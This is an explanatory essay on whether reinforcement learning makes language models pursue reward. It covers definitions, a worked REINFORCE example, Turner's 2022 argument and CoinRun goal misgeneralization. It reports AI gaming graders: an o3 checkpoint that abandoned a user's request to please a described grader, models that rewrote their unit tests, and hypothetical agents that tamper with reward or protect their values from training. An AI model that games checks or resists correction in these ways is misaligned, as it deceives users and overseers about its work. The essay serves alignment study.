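# Reward as a reinforcement signal rather than the trained system's goal

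## What reward does in training, and what it would mean to want it

In reinforcement learning, an AI system attempts a task, a scoring procedure gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training software adjusts the system so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Developers use the method heavily on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Textbooks tend to describe the learner as an agent that acts to maximize reward. That is a fair description of the procedure's purpose, but researchers disagree about whether it is also true of the trained system.

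Suppose a developer trains a language model to answer factual questions, using a program that compares each answer with an answer key and gives 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. After enough rounds, the model gets far more questions right. It may now want its answers to be correct, or it may want the 1s. It may also want neither and simply produce correct answers, as a pocket calculator does. As long as the key is right, all three possibilities can produce the same answers, so we cannot tell from the model's score which is true.

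### The parts of the training loop

In *ReSyn* (2026), a paper on generating training tasks automatically, each training round begins with a question from a collection. The model writes several candidate answers, and a checking program scores each one 1 or 0. A training step then makes the answers that scored 1 more likely and those that scored 0 less likely.

The model in this loop is the *policy*, a rule that gives each possible output a probability for each input. Asked for the capital of Australia, a policy might put 60% on Canberra and 30% on Sydney, and training shifts those numbers. *Policy gradient* methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO, raise the probability of outputs in proportion to how well they scored. The score is the *reward*, and it determines the size and direction of the change. It goes to the training software and ordinarily is not given to the model.

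The *grader* is whatever assigns the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes two main kinds. One is a program that checks something definite, such as whether a mathematical answer matches the expected one or whether code passes its tests. It always gives the same answer the same score and takes almost no compute to run. The other is a reward model, a second neural network that learns from human preferences to score answers no program can check. A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training can push the policy toward answers where the approximation fails.

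An *episode* is the stretch of actions that share one reward. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the simplest case for a language model, which is one prompt and one completion. For a model that works on a programming job for hours, the episode may include hundreds of actions. An episode also doesn't have to match a single transcript. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of a model that does some work and then earns a separate reward for confessing to any cheating in it, which puts the confession in a different episode from the work. Anyone who thinks a model wants reward therefore has to specify the stretch of actions over which it wants reward.

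Last, a *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model from partway through training. Developers make them routinely, and researchers can compare an early checkpoint with a late one to see what the training in between changed.

### Where reward enters a model's training

A language model learns a great deal before it receives any reward. The first and largest stage of its training is pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. A pretrained model can continue a document but is poor at answering questions. Lambert gave the pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with an executive order, a law on internet gambling and a treaty on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which has also been through the later stages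 of training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

The first of those later stages is usually instruction tuning, where the model learns to imitate good examples of questions and answers. Reinforcement learning follows, commonly in two forms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies, a reward model learns to score the preferred reply higher, and the policy then trains against that reward model. The newer form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) describes replacing the reward model with a verification function that gives a fixed reward if the answer is equivalent to the reference answer, and nothing otherwise. This is done partly to stop policies from exploiting a learned reward model, but it only suits tasks with answers that a program can check.

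The share of training devoted to reinforcement learning varies widely between models. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the pattern for training with human feedback, used about 10,000 examples for instruction tuning and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024, used about a million examples, a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek used checkable answers much more extensively to train its reasoning model R1. By Lambert's figures, reinforcement learning for R1 still took only 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining, though the share has been growing since.

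This order matters to the whole dispute because a language model has processed a great many pages about exams, examiners, incentives and reinforcement learning itself before it receives its first reward. It therefore very likely has a concept of a grader when reinforcement learning begins, unlike a game-playing network that starts from random numbers.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

When people say that a model "is after reward", they may mean any of four things.

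The weakest claim is that the system *gets high reward*, which describes its scores and implies nothing about what goes on inside it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. It scored very well without pursuing the coin, let alone the reward for collecting it.

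A model may also *represent the grader*, meaning that its internal workings carry information about a scoring process and what it scores highly. Suppose the question-answerer can read the answer key, which wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia. The model might register that "Sydney" would score 1 and still answer "Canberra", because knowing about a grader does not commit a model to acting on that knowledge. Højmark and colleagues allow for models that reason about oversight and then ignore it, or even work against it.

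If the model answers "Sydney" because the answer key lists Sydney, it is acting on a belief about the grader. Højmark's group, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, saw something similar in a late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They asked it for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should therefore give an even number, and returned 4. The researchers chose the transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

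The strongest claim is that the model *values reward for its own sake*. Philosophers would call this a terminal goal, whereas an instrumental goal serves some further end. A model that answers "Sydney" because the answer key marks it correct might want the reward of 1 for its own sake. It might instead give the same answer to protect some other goal, because it expects that low scores will lead training to alter that goal.

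How a system will behave when nobody is scoring it depends on which of these four things is true of it. A model that simply has a habit of answering correctly may well keep the habit. A model that works for a grader's approval has nothing definite to aim at once the grader is gone, and one that used good scores to protect another goal no longer has a reason to get them.

### Two definitions

In 2022, the AI researcher Alex Turner defined a *reward optimizer* as a system that earns a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. For the question-answerer, the first option might be writing a 1 into the score record without answering anything, and the second might be giving a correct answer whose score gets lost. In a later forecast, Turner specified "reliably" as more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The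 definition concerns only the system's choices, so a system could in principle meet it without explicitly representing reward internally. Turner introduced the term to argue that training does not generally produce such systems.

The second term, *reward-seeking*, is broader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines it as the extent to which a model has an internal picture of its grader and acts on its beliefs about what that grader favours. The degree can vary with the setting: the same model may rely on rules of thumb about pleasing users in ordinary chat and reason about graders when it writes code. The grader need not be part of training; it can be a test that evaluates the finished model or a monitor that watches it in use. The definition leaves open whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something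 else, because both lead to the same behaviour under oversight.

A model that shapes its code to suit the grader, but would rather finish the task unscored than collect a score for nothing, is reward-seeking but not a reward optimizer. The o3 checkpoint that returned 4 is slightly harder to classify, because it gave up the user's task in favour of the reward. But Turner's definition requires a reliable preference, which one hand-picked transcript cannot establish. Redwood Research describes a purer reward-seeker, much closer to Turner's idea, that chooses whatever leads to higher reward on the current episode. If it found a bug that let it overwrite the number used in training, it would do so even if the tests failed and the log showed a low score.

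The difference in wording has already produced an apparent contradiction. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on an AI safety forum, says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody has yet observed a reward-seeker, while Højmark and colleagues find evidence of reward-seeking in models from several developers. The post uses "reward-seeker" to mean a model that cares about reward for its own sake. Højmark and colleagues' evidence does not require that, so the two statements could both be correct.

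### Reward hacking and reward tampering

The term "reward hacking" has caused at least as much trouble. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which popularised the term, uses it for two different kinds of behaviour. One is finding an easy way to satisfy a badly written rule, as when a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess closes its eyes. The other is interfering with the mechanism that produces the reward, as when a board-game player tampers with the sensor that counts its score.

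In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) call the second kind *reward tampering*, which is improper influence on the function that computes the reward or on the information that function receives. *Reward hacking* can then have the narrower meaning of scoring well by an unintended solution, which many researchers also call specification gaming. For example, a coding model is hacking if it writes the expected test results straight into its program, so that the tests pass but the program does nothing useful, and it is tampering if it edits the script that reports the score. Everitt's group analysed what agents that set out to maximize the reward they observe would have reason to do, but did not show that training produces such agents.

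The line between reward hacking and reward tampering is not clear. By Everitt's definition, the robot that shuts its eyes is arguably tampering, since it has cut off the information its reward depends on. Redwood Research trained two models that learned to rewrite the unit tests (small programs that check whether code works) that determined their reward. Højmark and colleagues call these models reward hackers, though rewriting the tests changes the grader and so could also count as tampering.

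Neither kind of behaviour reveals a motive on its own. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can pick up the habit of marking difficult tests to be skipped without ever reasoning about how it is scored. A reward-seeker may also behave impeccably for as long as it believes that good behaviour is rewarded.

The term "reward hacking" is also ambiguous, which matters when reading reports of misbehaviour in finished models. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes exploiting a faulty training reward from cheating at a task set in a prompt. A model that flatters people because its reward model favoured flattery is exploiting a faulty reward, but it has no task to cheat at. A model can also cheat at a task when there is no training reward to exploit. One example in a dataset of such cheats is a request for a haiku that will be graded by counting syllables and nature words.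 The reply begins with the word "tree" repeated five times. Such cheating need not come from a faulty reward. Training on documents about reward hacking can cause it, and some researchers suspect that sound training in persistence can too. The two kinds of reward hacking nearly coincide only in a reward-seeker, a model for which a high training reward is itself the task.

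## A small question-answerer trained step by step

The rule that turns a score into a change in the model takes a few lines to derive. When we apply it to a model with two adjustable numbers, we can calculate when training strengthens a tendency to follow the grader and when it cannot.

### The update rule

A neural network's behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Write θ for the whole list, q for a question, y for the answer the model gives, and π(y | q) for the probability that the policy gives that answer. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the REINFORCE rule, which changes the parameters after each scored answer by

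Δθ = α × (r − b) × ∇ log π(y | q)

The change in the parameters is the product of the learning rate α, the reward minus a baseline b, and the gradient of the log-probability of the answer given. The learning rate sets the general size of the steps. The baseline is a reference score, often the average of recent rewards. The gradient gives the rate at which raising each parameter would make this answer more likely. The update therefore moves the parameters to make the answer more likely if it scored above the baseline, and less likely if it scored below.

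The rule comes from trying to raise the average reward, which is the sum over all possible answers of π(y | q) × r(y). The gradient of that sum is the sum of r(y) × ∇π(y | q). No computer can add this up for a language model, because there are far too many possible answers. But as Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, point out, the way round this needs only one identity from calculus, ∇π = π × ∇ log π. Substituting it in gives

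∇(average reward) = sum over answers of π(y | q) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y | q)

The right-hand side is now an average over the model's answers, weighted by how often the model gives each one. So the training software can sample one answer, multiply its reward by the gradient of its log-probability, and get an estimate that is noisy but correct on average.

The baseline makes the estimate less noisy without shifting its average. *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) includes a short proof that the average stays the same. Subtracting b from every reward changes the average update by b times the sum of ∇π(y | q) over all answers. The probabilities always add up to 1, so that sum is the gradient of a constant, which is zero.

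Reward enters this rule only as a multiplier. The policy computes its answer from the question, and the reward doesn't exist until the answer is finished. Williams imagined the reward reaching every unit in the network, but each unit used it only to adjust its weights, never to choose an output.

In Williams's version for whole episodes, a single reward arrives at the end and multiplies the summed gradients from every step. Lambert describes the same arrangement in several methods for language models, where every token (the word or word fragment the model writes at each step) gets the same score. If a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, a high score therefore makes all of that reasoning more likely, including any parts that didn't help produce the right answer.

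### A model with two weights

Now take a model that answers questions with two options, a true answer T and a false answer F. It picks T with probability p, and two weights determine p through the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)):

log-odds of T = w_k·x_k + w_g·x_g

Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of the true answer, and log-odds of 2 mean about 88%. The feature x_k stands for the model's knowledge and equals 1 on every question, because the model always has the relevant fact. The feature x_g stands for the model's prediction about the grader. It is +1 if the model predicts that the grader will mark T right and −1 if it predicts that the grader will mark F right. In this example, these predictions are always correct. The knowledge weight w_k and the grader weight w_g both start at 0, so at first the model answers at random.

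This model is a single unit of a kind that Williams analysed. For each weight, the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p) times the feature when the model answers T, and −p times the feature when it answers F. The model gives T with probability p and F with probability 1 − p, so the average gradient on a question is

p(1 − p)(r_T − r_F) × feature

where r_T and r_F are the rewards for the two answers. The baseline has cancelled out.

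Suppose the grader is always right, so T earns 1, F earns 0, and x_g is always +1. Since p starts at 0.5, p(1 − p) is 0.25. In a step of size 1, both weights gain 0.25 on average.

The model answers T half the time. With no baseline, each weight gains 0.5 when the model answers T and doesn't change when it answers F, because the reward is then 0. The average gain is 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, answering T adds 0.25 to each weight, and so does answering F, because a negative score multiplies a negative gradient. The average gain is the same, but the first step no longer depends on which answer the model gives.

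As long as the grader is always right, the two weights receive identical updates at every step, and any split of the same total between them would give the same answers and the same score. A change in the situation would reveal the split. If training leaves both weights at 2, the model's log-odds are 4 when it expects an accurate grader, and it gives the true answer 98% of the time. Without a grader, x_g is 0 and the figure falls to 88%. If the model expects the grader to reward the false answer, the two weights' contributions cancel and the figure falls back to 50%.

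The even split also depends on my choice to give both features size 1. If the prediction about the grader were ±0.1 instead of ±1, w_g would gain only 0.025 in the first step. So a feature's strength before reinforcement learning begins affects how much of the credit it gets, even when the rewards are the same.

### When the grader makes mistakes

Now suppose the grader is wrong on 10% of questions. For example, its answer key might list Sydney as the capital of Australia. On those questions F earns 1 and T earns 0, so r_T − r_F is −1. The model predicts the error, so x_g = −1.

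The knowledge weight gains 0.25 on the 90% of questions that are good and loses 0.25 on the 10% that are bad, for an average gain of 0.20. The grader weight, w_g, gains 0.25 on all of them, because on the bad questions the reward difference and the feature both change sign and the two minus signs cancel.

A gap of 0.05 seems small, but it has to keep growing if the score is to approach its maximum. Where the grader is wrong, the log-odds of the true answer are w_k − w_g, and the model can earn the reward more often than not only if w_g exceeds w_k. Applying the average update again and again, in steps of size 1, gives these figures:

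| Steps | w_k | w_g | Chance of the true answer where the grader is right | Chance of the true answer where the grader is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 61% | 49% |
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 93% | 38% |
| 100 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 99% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 99.9% | 0.5% |

The knowledge weight, w_k, stops growing fairly early, while the grader weight keeps rising. Once the model almost always answers correctly where the grader is right, it learns little more from those questions, and the questions with wrong marks keep w_k from growing.

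After ten steps, the model gives the true answer on more than a third of the questions where that answer earns no reward. Someone who tested only that checkpoint would see a model that is mostly accurate and only moderately influenced by the grader. The model develops its strong preference for the grader's answer later, from the minority of questions where the true answer and the rewarded answer differ.

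### When the model has no thought of the grader

If the grader is still faulty but the model has no prediction about it, x_g is 0 on every question. The average update to w_g is then p(1 − p)(r_T − r_F) × 0 = 0 at every step, so w_g never changes.

The knowledge weight still gains 0.20 in the first step and continues to grow. The model ends up giving the true answer almost every time and receiving the reward on about 90% of questions. A policy that followed the grader would receive it on all of them. Training moves the model toward higher average reward, but the reward it misses doesn't change w_g, because a weight changes only if the feature it multiplies was active when the model produced a scored answer.

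Reward strengthens whatever computation produced the answer. If no part of that computation concerned the grader, reward can't strengthen any computation about the grader, even if the model is missing out on a lot of reward. This is the core of the view that reward is a reinforcement signal and not a goal.

The objection rests mainly on the case where x_g is not zero. If the model has a prediction about the grader on only one question in a hundred, w_g increases by an average of 0.0025 per question at the start. That increase is small, but every question with such a prediction pushes w_g in the same direction. It would be surprising if x_g were exactly zero on every question in a pretrained language model.

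The example also exposes a gap in a popular argument. The online essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* objects to comparing reinforcement learning with giving a dog biscuits for sitting. According to the essay, a closer comparison is breeding from the dogs that sit and killing those that don't, so that no dog ever receives a biscuit. This describes the update well, but the essay then concludes that a learned goal obviously won't be to get more reward, since the model is never shown the reward.

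I don't think that follows. The two-weight model never observes its reward either. It has only a prediction of how the grader will mark, and the arithmetic shows that the weight on that prediction grows faster than the weight on the truth. So a policy can come to depend on what it expects the reward to be, even if it can't observe the reward.

### What PPO and group-relative methods add

Few developers train large models with the plain rule. PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), makes it practical to take several steps on the same batch of answers. Because those steps may move the policy a long way based on only a few samples, PPO compares each answer's current probability with its probability when the model gave it, and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a set range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a rewarded answer began at 50%,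 PPO stops pushing it up on that batch once it passes 60%. On seven simulated robotics tasks, scored so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1, the method averaged 0.82 with this limit and −0.39 without it.

PPO usually also trains a value function, which predicts future reward and serves as a more refined baseline. Schulman and colleagues allow the value function to share parameters with the policy, although they kept the two separate in the robotics tests. Sharing bears on the dispute because training then directly builds a prediction of reward into the network that chooses the answers. This prediction isn't quite x_g, because it estimates how well things are going rather than comparing two candidate answers. But it makes the network more likely to carry some information about its score. According to Lambert, the value function in language model training is usually a separate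 copy of the model.

Group-relative methods don't use a value function. The best known, GRPO, samples several answers to one question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If three answers out of four are right, the right ones score about +0.58 each and the wrong one about −1.73. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the group provides no learning signal.

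Davis and Recht showed that, for right-or-wrong rewards, plain REINFORCE, GRPO and methods that train only on successful answers all raise some increasing function of the probability of a correct answer. In the example with the faulty grader, GRPO with large groups would roughly double both first-step gains, to 0.40 for the knowledge weight and 0.50 for the grader weight, leaving their ratio unchanged. A weight whose feature is zero would still gain nothing.

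### Supervised training has the same shape

Reward isn't essential to the argument. In supervised training, the developer supplies the correct answer and the software adjusts the model to make that answer more likely. The quantity it reduces is the loss, here the negative log-probability of the supplied answer. The update is

Δθ = α × ∇ log π(y* | q)

where y* is the supplied answer. This is REINFORCE with the reward fixed at 1, no baseline, and an answer that comes from the developer and not from the model. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) writes supervised training in just this way, as a policy update that gives the supplied token a coefficient of 1.

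In another run of the example, the supplied answers come from an answer key, and x_g is the model's prediction of what the key lists. If the key is wrong on 10% of questions, the first step adds an average of 0.40 to the knowledge weight and 0.50 to the grader weight, exactly double the gains from REINFORCE. If the model makes no prediction about the key, w_g again gains nothing.

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) worked out the general explanation for this doubling in *On the Generalization of SFT*. They rewrote the supervised update as a policy gradient in which the reward is 1 for an exact match with the supplied answer and 0 otherwise, with each update divided by the probability the model gave that answer. At the start of the example that probability is 0.5, so the division doubles the step.

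The difference is much larger for unlikely answers. If the true answer has a probability of 1%, supervised training moves the knowledge weight by 0.99, while REINFORCE moves it by about 0.01 on average, because the model rarely gives the answer that would earn the reward. Davis and Recht conclude that this kind of reinforcement learning can't make progress on questions the model never gets right. Supervised training can still make progress on those questions because it is given the answers.

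Wu and colleagues think the large steps also do harm by making the model fit rare examples too closely. They multiplied each token's update by its probability, which cancels the division. Across five mathematics benchmarks, a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, then gained an average of 15.7 percentage points over its starting score, compared with 2.1 from ordinary supervised training. The weighting therefore substantially affects what a model learns, even though it doesn't change the direction of each update.

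Few people suppose that a model trained to predict text must want a low loss. A commenter on the essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* says that some reinforcement learning methods maximize reward only in the sense that text predictors minimize their prediction error, by acquiring rules of thumb that happen to have that result. If "training reduces the loss, so the model wants a low loss" is a bad argument, then the same argument about reward is no better. But supervised training, which uses no reward, can also teach a model to predict what an answer key lists, errors included.

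### What two weights leave out

The result for x_g = 0 is exact only while the features stay fixed. A deep network computes its features in earlier layers, which training also changes. Suppose the question contains a clue s to how the grader will mark, equal to +1 or −1, and an earlier weight v determines how strongly x_g reflects it, so that x_g = v·s. The gradient for w_g is now proportional to v, and the gradient for v is proportional to w_g. If both weights are exactly zero, neither ever changes. But if both start at 0.01, each gains 0.0025 in the first step, a quarter of its size, and the larger each becomes, the faster the other grows.

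Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, so training can build a feature for predicting the grader from very little, provided that the input contains a usable clue and following it increases reward. "Nothing to reinforce" is therefore best read as a claim about speed and starting points. A model that begins with a clear representation of its grader has a long head start over one that must build it from very little, and by the time the second model has done so, other habits may already be getting most of the available reward. Davis and Recht's constraint also applies, since the model must sometimes give the answer the grader prefers before any reward can favour it.

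The number w_g only connects the model's predictions about marking to its answers, and a large w_g means that the answers follow those predictions. That may be enough to count as reward-seeking on the broad definition, which is acting on beliefs about what the grader favours. It doesn't make the model a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because the model never has the option of taking the reward without doing the task. A large w_g also doesn't show that the model wants reward or plans to get more of it.

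I stipulated even the feature's label. Suppose that the answer key's mistakes are all popular misconceptions, and that most people know the truth on every other question. Then a feature meaning "the answer most people would give" has the same value as x_g on every question and receives the same updates. The trained model would say Sydney because people commonly say Sydney, and it would contain no representation of a grader. To tell the two features apart, we would need questions on which the popular answer and the grader's answer differ.

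## The 2022 argument that reward is not the goal

Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) is the best-known argument against the idea that trained systems have reward as their goal. Turner was disagreeing with the field's textbooks. The standard introduction defines reinforcement learning as learning how to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and Turner had still believed that this described trained systems while doing a doctorate on the theory of the subject.

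Turner predicts that deep reinforcement learning, the kind that trains large neural networks, won't produce agents that value reward above all and for its own sake. Turner also prefers to treat a reward as a reinforcement schedule, which determines when training strengthens whatever the system has just been doing. Developers usually treat a reward as a statement of how good an outcome is, such as having rubbish cleared up.

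### The pizza and the button

Turner's reasoning for the prediction comes down to six steps:

1. In policy gradient training, a reward makes actions like those that led to it more likely in similar situations.
2. That change builds on whatever the network was computing when it acted, because training can extend an existing concept more easily than it can create a new one.
3. A system that is doing a task is mostly computing things about the task, and little or nothing about reward.
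4. Training therefore builds up goals that concern the task.
5. If the system later discovers that it could seize control of the reward, it will judge that option by the goals it already has, and those goals give it no reason to.
6. So reward probably won't be the main thing a trained system wants.

Turner uses an evening out to illustrate how goals build up. You go for pizza with friends after work, and the taste of a bite releases reward in your brain. Your brain then picks out the thoughts that led to the reward, a step called credit assignment, and makes them more likely in similar situations. Those thoughts might be that it would be fun to see your friends, that the pizza place was close, and that it was time to get your wallet out. None of them is about reward, so strengthening them doesn't make you want reward.

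If you had instead spent the walk thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, that thought would get some of the credit, and next time you would be slightly more inclined to act for reward. Turner accepts that people can become reward optimizers this way, but the most direct route starts with someone who already acts for the sake of reward. Even that person has other thoughts on the way to the pizza, and those thoughts get credit too.

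In the other example, a human trains a robot to collect rubbish by pressing a button each time the robot puts some in the bin. Turner calls this the "cognition-updater" button, to avoid the pleasant associations of the word "reward". Eventually the robot learns what the button does and considers pressing it. It can foresee that doing so would strengthen its tendency to press the button. But training has only strengthened its thoughts about rubbish, and a robot that wants rubbish in bins has no reason to want a stronger tendency to press buttons. Turner adds a remark by Quintin Pope, another researcher, that the robot might want control of the button anyway, so that nobody could use it to change the robot's values. That would be a reason to worry about the robot, but its motive would be to protect its values rather than to get reward.

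The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the system has no thoughts about reward to begin with. An untrained robot might think "if I put this away, I'll get reward", and training could strengthen that thought. Turner replies that a robot working in a room with blue walls might just as well think "if I put this away, the wall will be blue", and come to care about blue walls. Turner sees no reason to single out either thought.

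The comparison is a poor one, though, because the wall is blue whatever the robot does, whereas the reward depends on its putting the rubbish away. A thought that links tidying to reward is therefore true, and it could help the robot choose what to do. The reply does establish that the thought needs a source. A network that starts from random numbers has no obvious one, as in the two-weight model where x_g is zero. A pretrained language model does have one, which is why Turner later gave up this reply.

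### Convergence theorems and evolution

Some theorems guarantee that a reinforcement learning algorithm will eventually find the policy that earns the most reward. If these theorems applied to real systems, arguments about what reward strengthens during training would hardly matter.

Turner's example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly passes those values back to the situations that lead there. Suppose taking cocaine earns a reward of 1,000, the nearest cocaine is a hundred steps away, and each step back reduces the value by 1%. The table will eventually assign a value of about 366 to setting out for the cocaine, compared with a reward of 10 for staying at home. An agent that follows the table will therefore go and get the cocaine, even though it has never taken any.

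People's brains don't force them to do this, because people don't explore the way the theorems require. A learner that tried every action at least once would soon die. Turner concludes that the theorems have no bearing on agents that learn in the real world, including on whether they will discover that pressing their own reward button is rewarding.

The reply is right about the guarantee, but training could still take a system a long way toward maximizing reward without reaching the maximum. The reply also depends on the system not stumbling on the button. Turner accepts that if a robot happened to press it early in training, the reward would make the robot more likely to press it again. The proposed remedy is to keep the button out of reach until the robot can understand what pressing it would do. This is sensible, but it makes the prediction depend partly on how careful the developers are.

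A more common argument is that training selects systems for high reward, so it should produce systems that want high reward. Turner replies that selecting for something does not always produce a creature that wants it. Evolution selected our ancestors for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on copies of their genes, including through relatives. But people mostly don't try to maximize it. They want food, company and children, and few of them donate sperm or eggs.

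A single counterexample disproves the general rule but doesn't show how often the rule fails. The comparison with evolution may also make Turner's argument look stronger than it is. Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness for evolution to strengthen, whereas a language model has a concept of a grader. The usual explanation for why humans evolved to pursue substitutes for fitness is that the substitutes were easier to learn from, since people eat far more often than they have children. But for a model trained on thousands of graded exercises, the question of what the grader will accept comes up in every one.

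Turner also gives a more direct reply. Suppose a robot gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Selecting for reward then selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects, so it can't favour a robot that wants reward over one that wants either of those things.

The two-weight model is consistent with the reply only if the grader is always right. When the grader made mistakes, the grader weight became dominant. For simplicity, Turner chose a case in which the reward always matches the intended goal, and the reply gets weaker the more often the two differ.

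### Why a robot might refuse to rewire itself

Wireheading is when a system takes control of its own reward signal and turns it up. Turner thinks that most intelligent systems would choose not to do this. A robot that wants rubbish cleared up can foresee that pressing its reward button would turn it into a robot that wants to press the button and leaves the rubbish where it is. The same reasoning applies to almost any other goal. Turner uses it to explain why people who love their dogs don't want to become people who care only about stimulating their own brains.

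For this to work, the robot must have a fairly settled goal before it gets the chance to press the button, and it must be clever enough to see how pressing it would change that goal. Turner expects goals about the task to form first, and any interest in reward to come later and stay weaker. A robot that can think this far ahead about its own training may also see that scoring well protects its goals from further changes. So it could refuse to wirehead and still be reward-seeking in the broad sense.

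Turner acknowledges that some people do care strongly about reward, and calls this the strongest remaining evidence against the argument. In a footnote, Turner considers a choice between eating pizza without pleasure and having the pleasure without the pizza. Turner guesses that most people would take the pleasure, which is very nearly the choice that defines a reward optimizer.

Turner suspects that pleasure differs from the brain's reward signal, and a single choice about pizza doesn't establish a reliable preference across many tasks. But the footnote suggests that a mind with many ordinary goals can still take the reward when someone offers it separately.

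### What the argument covers, and where it came from

In a note added in September 2023, Turner limited the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and PPO. A model-based method also learns to predict how the world will respond and can search for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so reward is much closer to being its goal by design. However, a network trained by a model-free method may also learn to plan internally, so the distinction is not sharp.

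Two later remarks in the essay limit the argument further. Turner had not yet analysed what happens when reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained language model. Turner also noted that if a system trains on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets, every task could strengthen its thoughts about reward, while only the relevant task strengthens each particular skill. Developers now train language models this way, with pretraining followed by a broad mixture of tasks, so the argument was least complete for the systems that people most want to apply it to.

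*Utility ≠ Reward* (2019), an earlier essay by Vlad Mikulik, had already made part of the case by distinguishing between what a system is optimised for and what it is optimising for. A bottle cap has been heavily optimised, but it doesn't pursue anything. Mikulik then imagined an agent that learns to find the exits of mazes in which every exit door is red. In new mazes, the exit doors are blue and there are red objects elsewhere. The agent might still find the exits, or it might lose its ability to navigate and walk into walls. It might also go skilfully to the red objects, in which case it has kept its abilities but has a goal that nobody intended.

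Mikulik also argued that a policy can't have the reward as its objective, since it chooses each action without access to the reward. This doesn't follow, because a policy can act on a prediction of its reward. The argument about dog biscuits has the same flaw.

The two writers draw different practical conclusions. Mikulik still treats the reward as a possible target and worries that the system's own goal will differ from it. Turner advises developers to ask what each reward will strengthen instead of looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize, because no trained system will maximize it.

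### The agent that ran past the coin

Mikulik's maze was a thought experiment, but researchers soon built real versions of the problem. The most famous is the coin-collecting agent in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). The agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for anything else. It saw only the pixels on the screen and trained with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 computer-generated levels, all of which had the coin at the far right, beside a wall.

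The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

An agent that runs right will pick up some coins by accident, so Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a similar *CoinRun* agent with a script that only moved or jumped to the right. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels, and the script in 55.50%. The researchers attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, they found the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

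When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, the agent missed it far less often in the tests, and randomizing more levels reduced the misses further. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues reproduced the failure with the coin fixed at the end of each level. When they instead scattered coins across the rightmost 20% of each level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

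Varying the training didn't always work so quickly. In Langosco's mazes, an agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

The experiment most relevant to Turner's argument is less well known. The agent's value function, which PPO trains, shared its lower layers with the policy. Langosco's group found that the value function predicted the most reward at the end of the level, and that whether or not a coin was there made no discernible difference. They then made the end wall permeable. An agent that followed its own reward predictions would have stopped at the wall, or gone through it and come back. This agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through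 and kept running right. The policy therefore did not follow the reward predictions made within its own network.

This result fits the 2022 argument very well. Training rewarded the agent only for collecting coins, but produced an agent that pursued neither the reward nor the coin. That should worry the designers too, since they wanted a coin collector and specified the reward correctly. A system that doesn't pursue reward may still pursue something its developers never had in mind, so Turner's conclusion is less reassuring than it is sometimes taken to be.

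The experiment is much less informative about whether a more sophisticated system would want reward. This network started from random numbers and had nothing like a concept of a grader. Placing the coin randomly separated it from the right-hand wall, but no level separated the coin from the reward, so an agent that wanted coins would have behaved the same in every level as one that wanted reward.

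### Where the goblins came from

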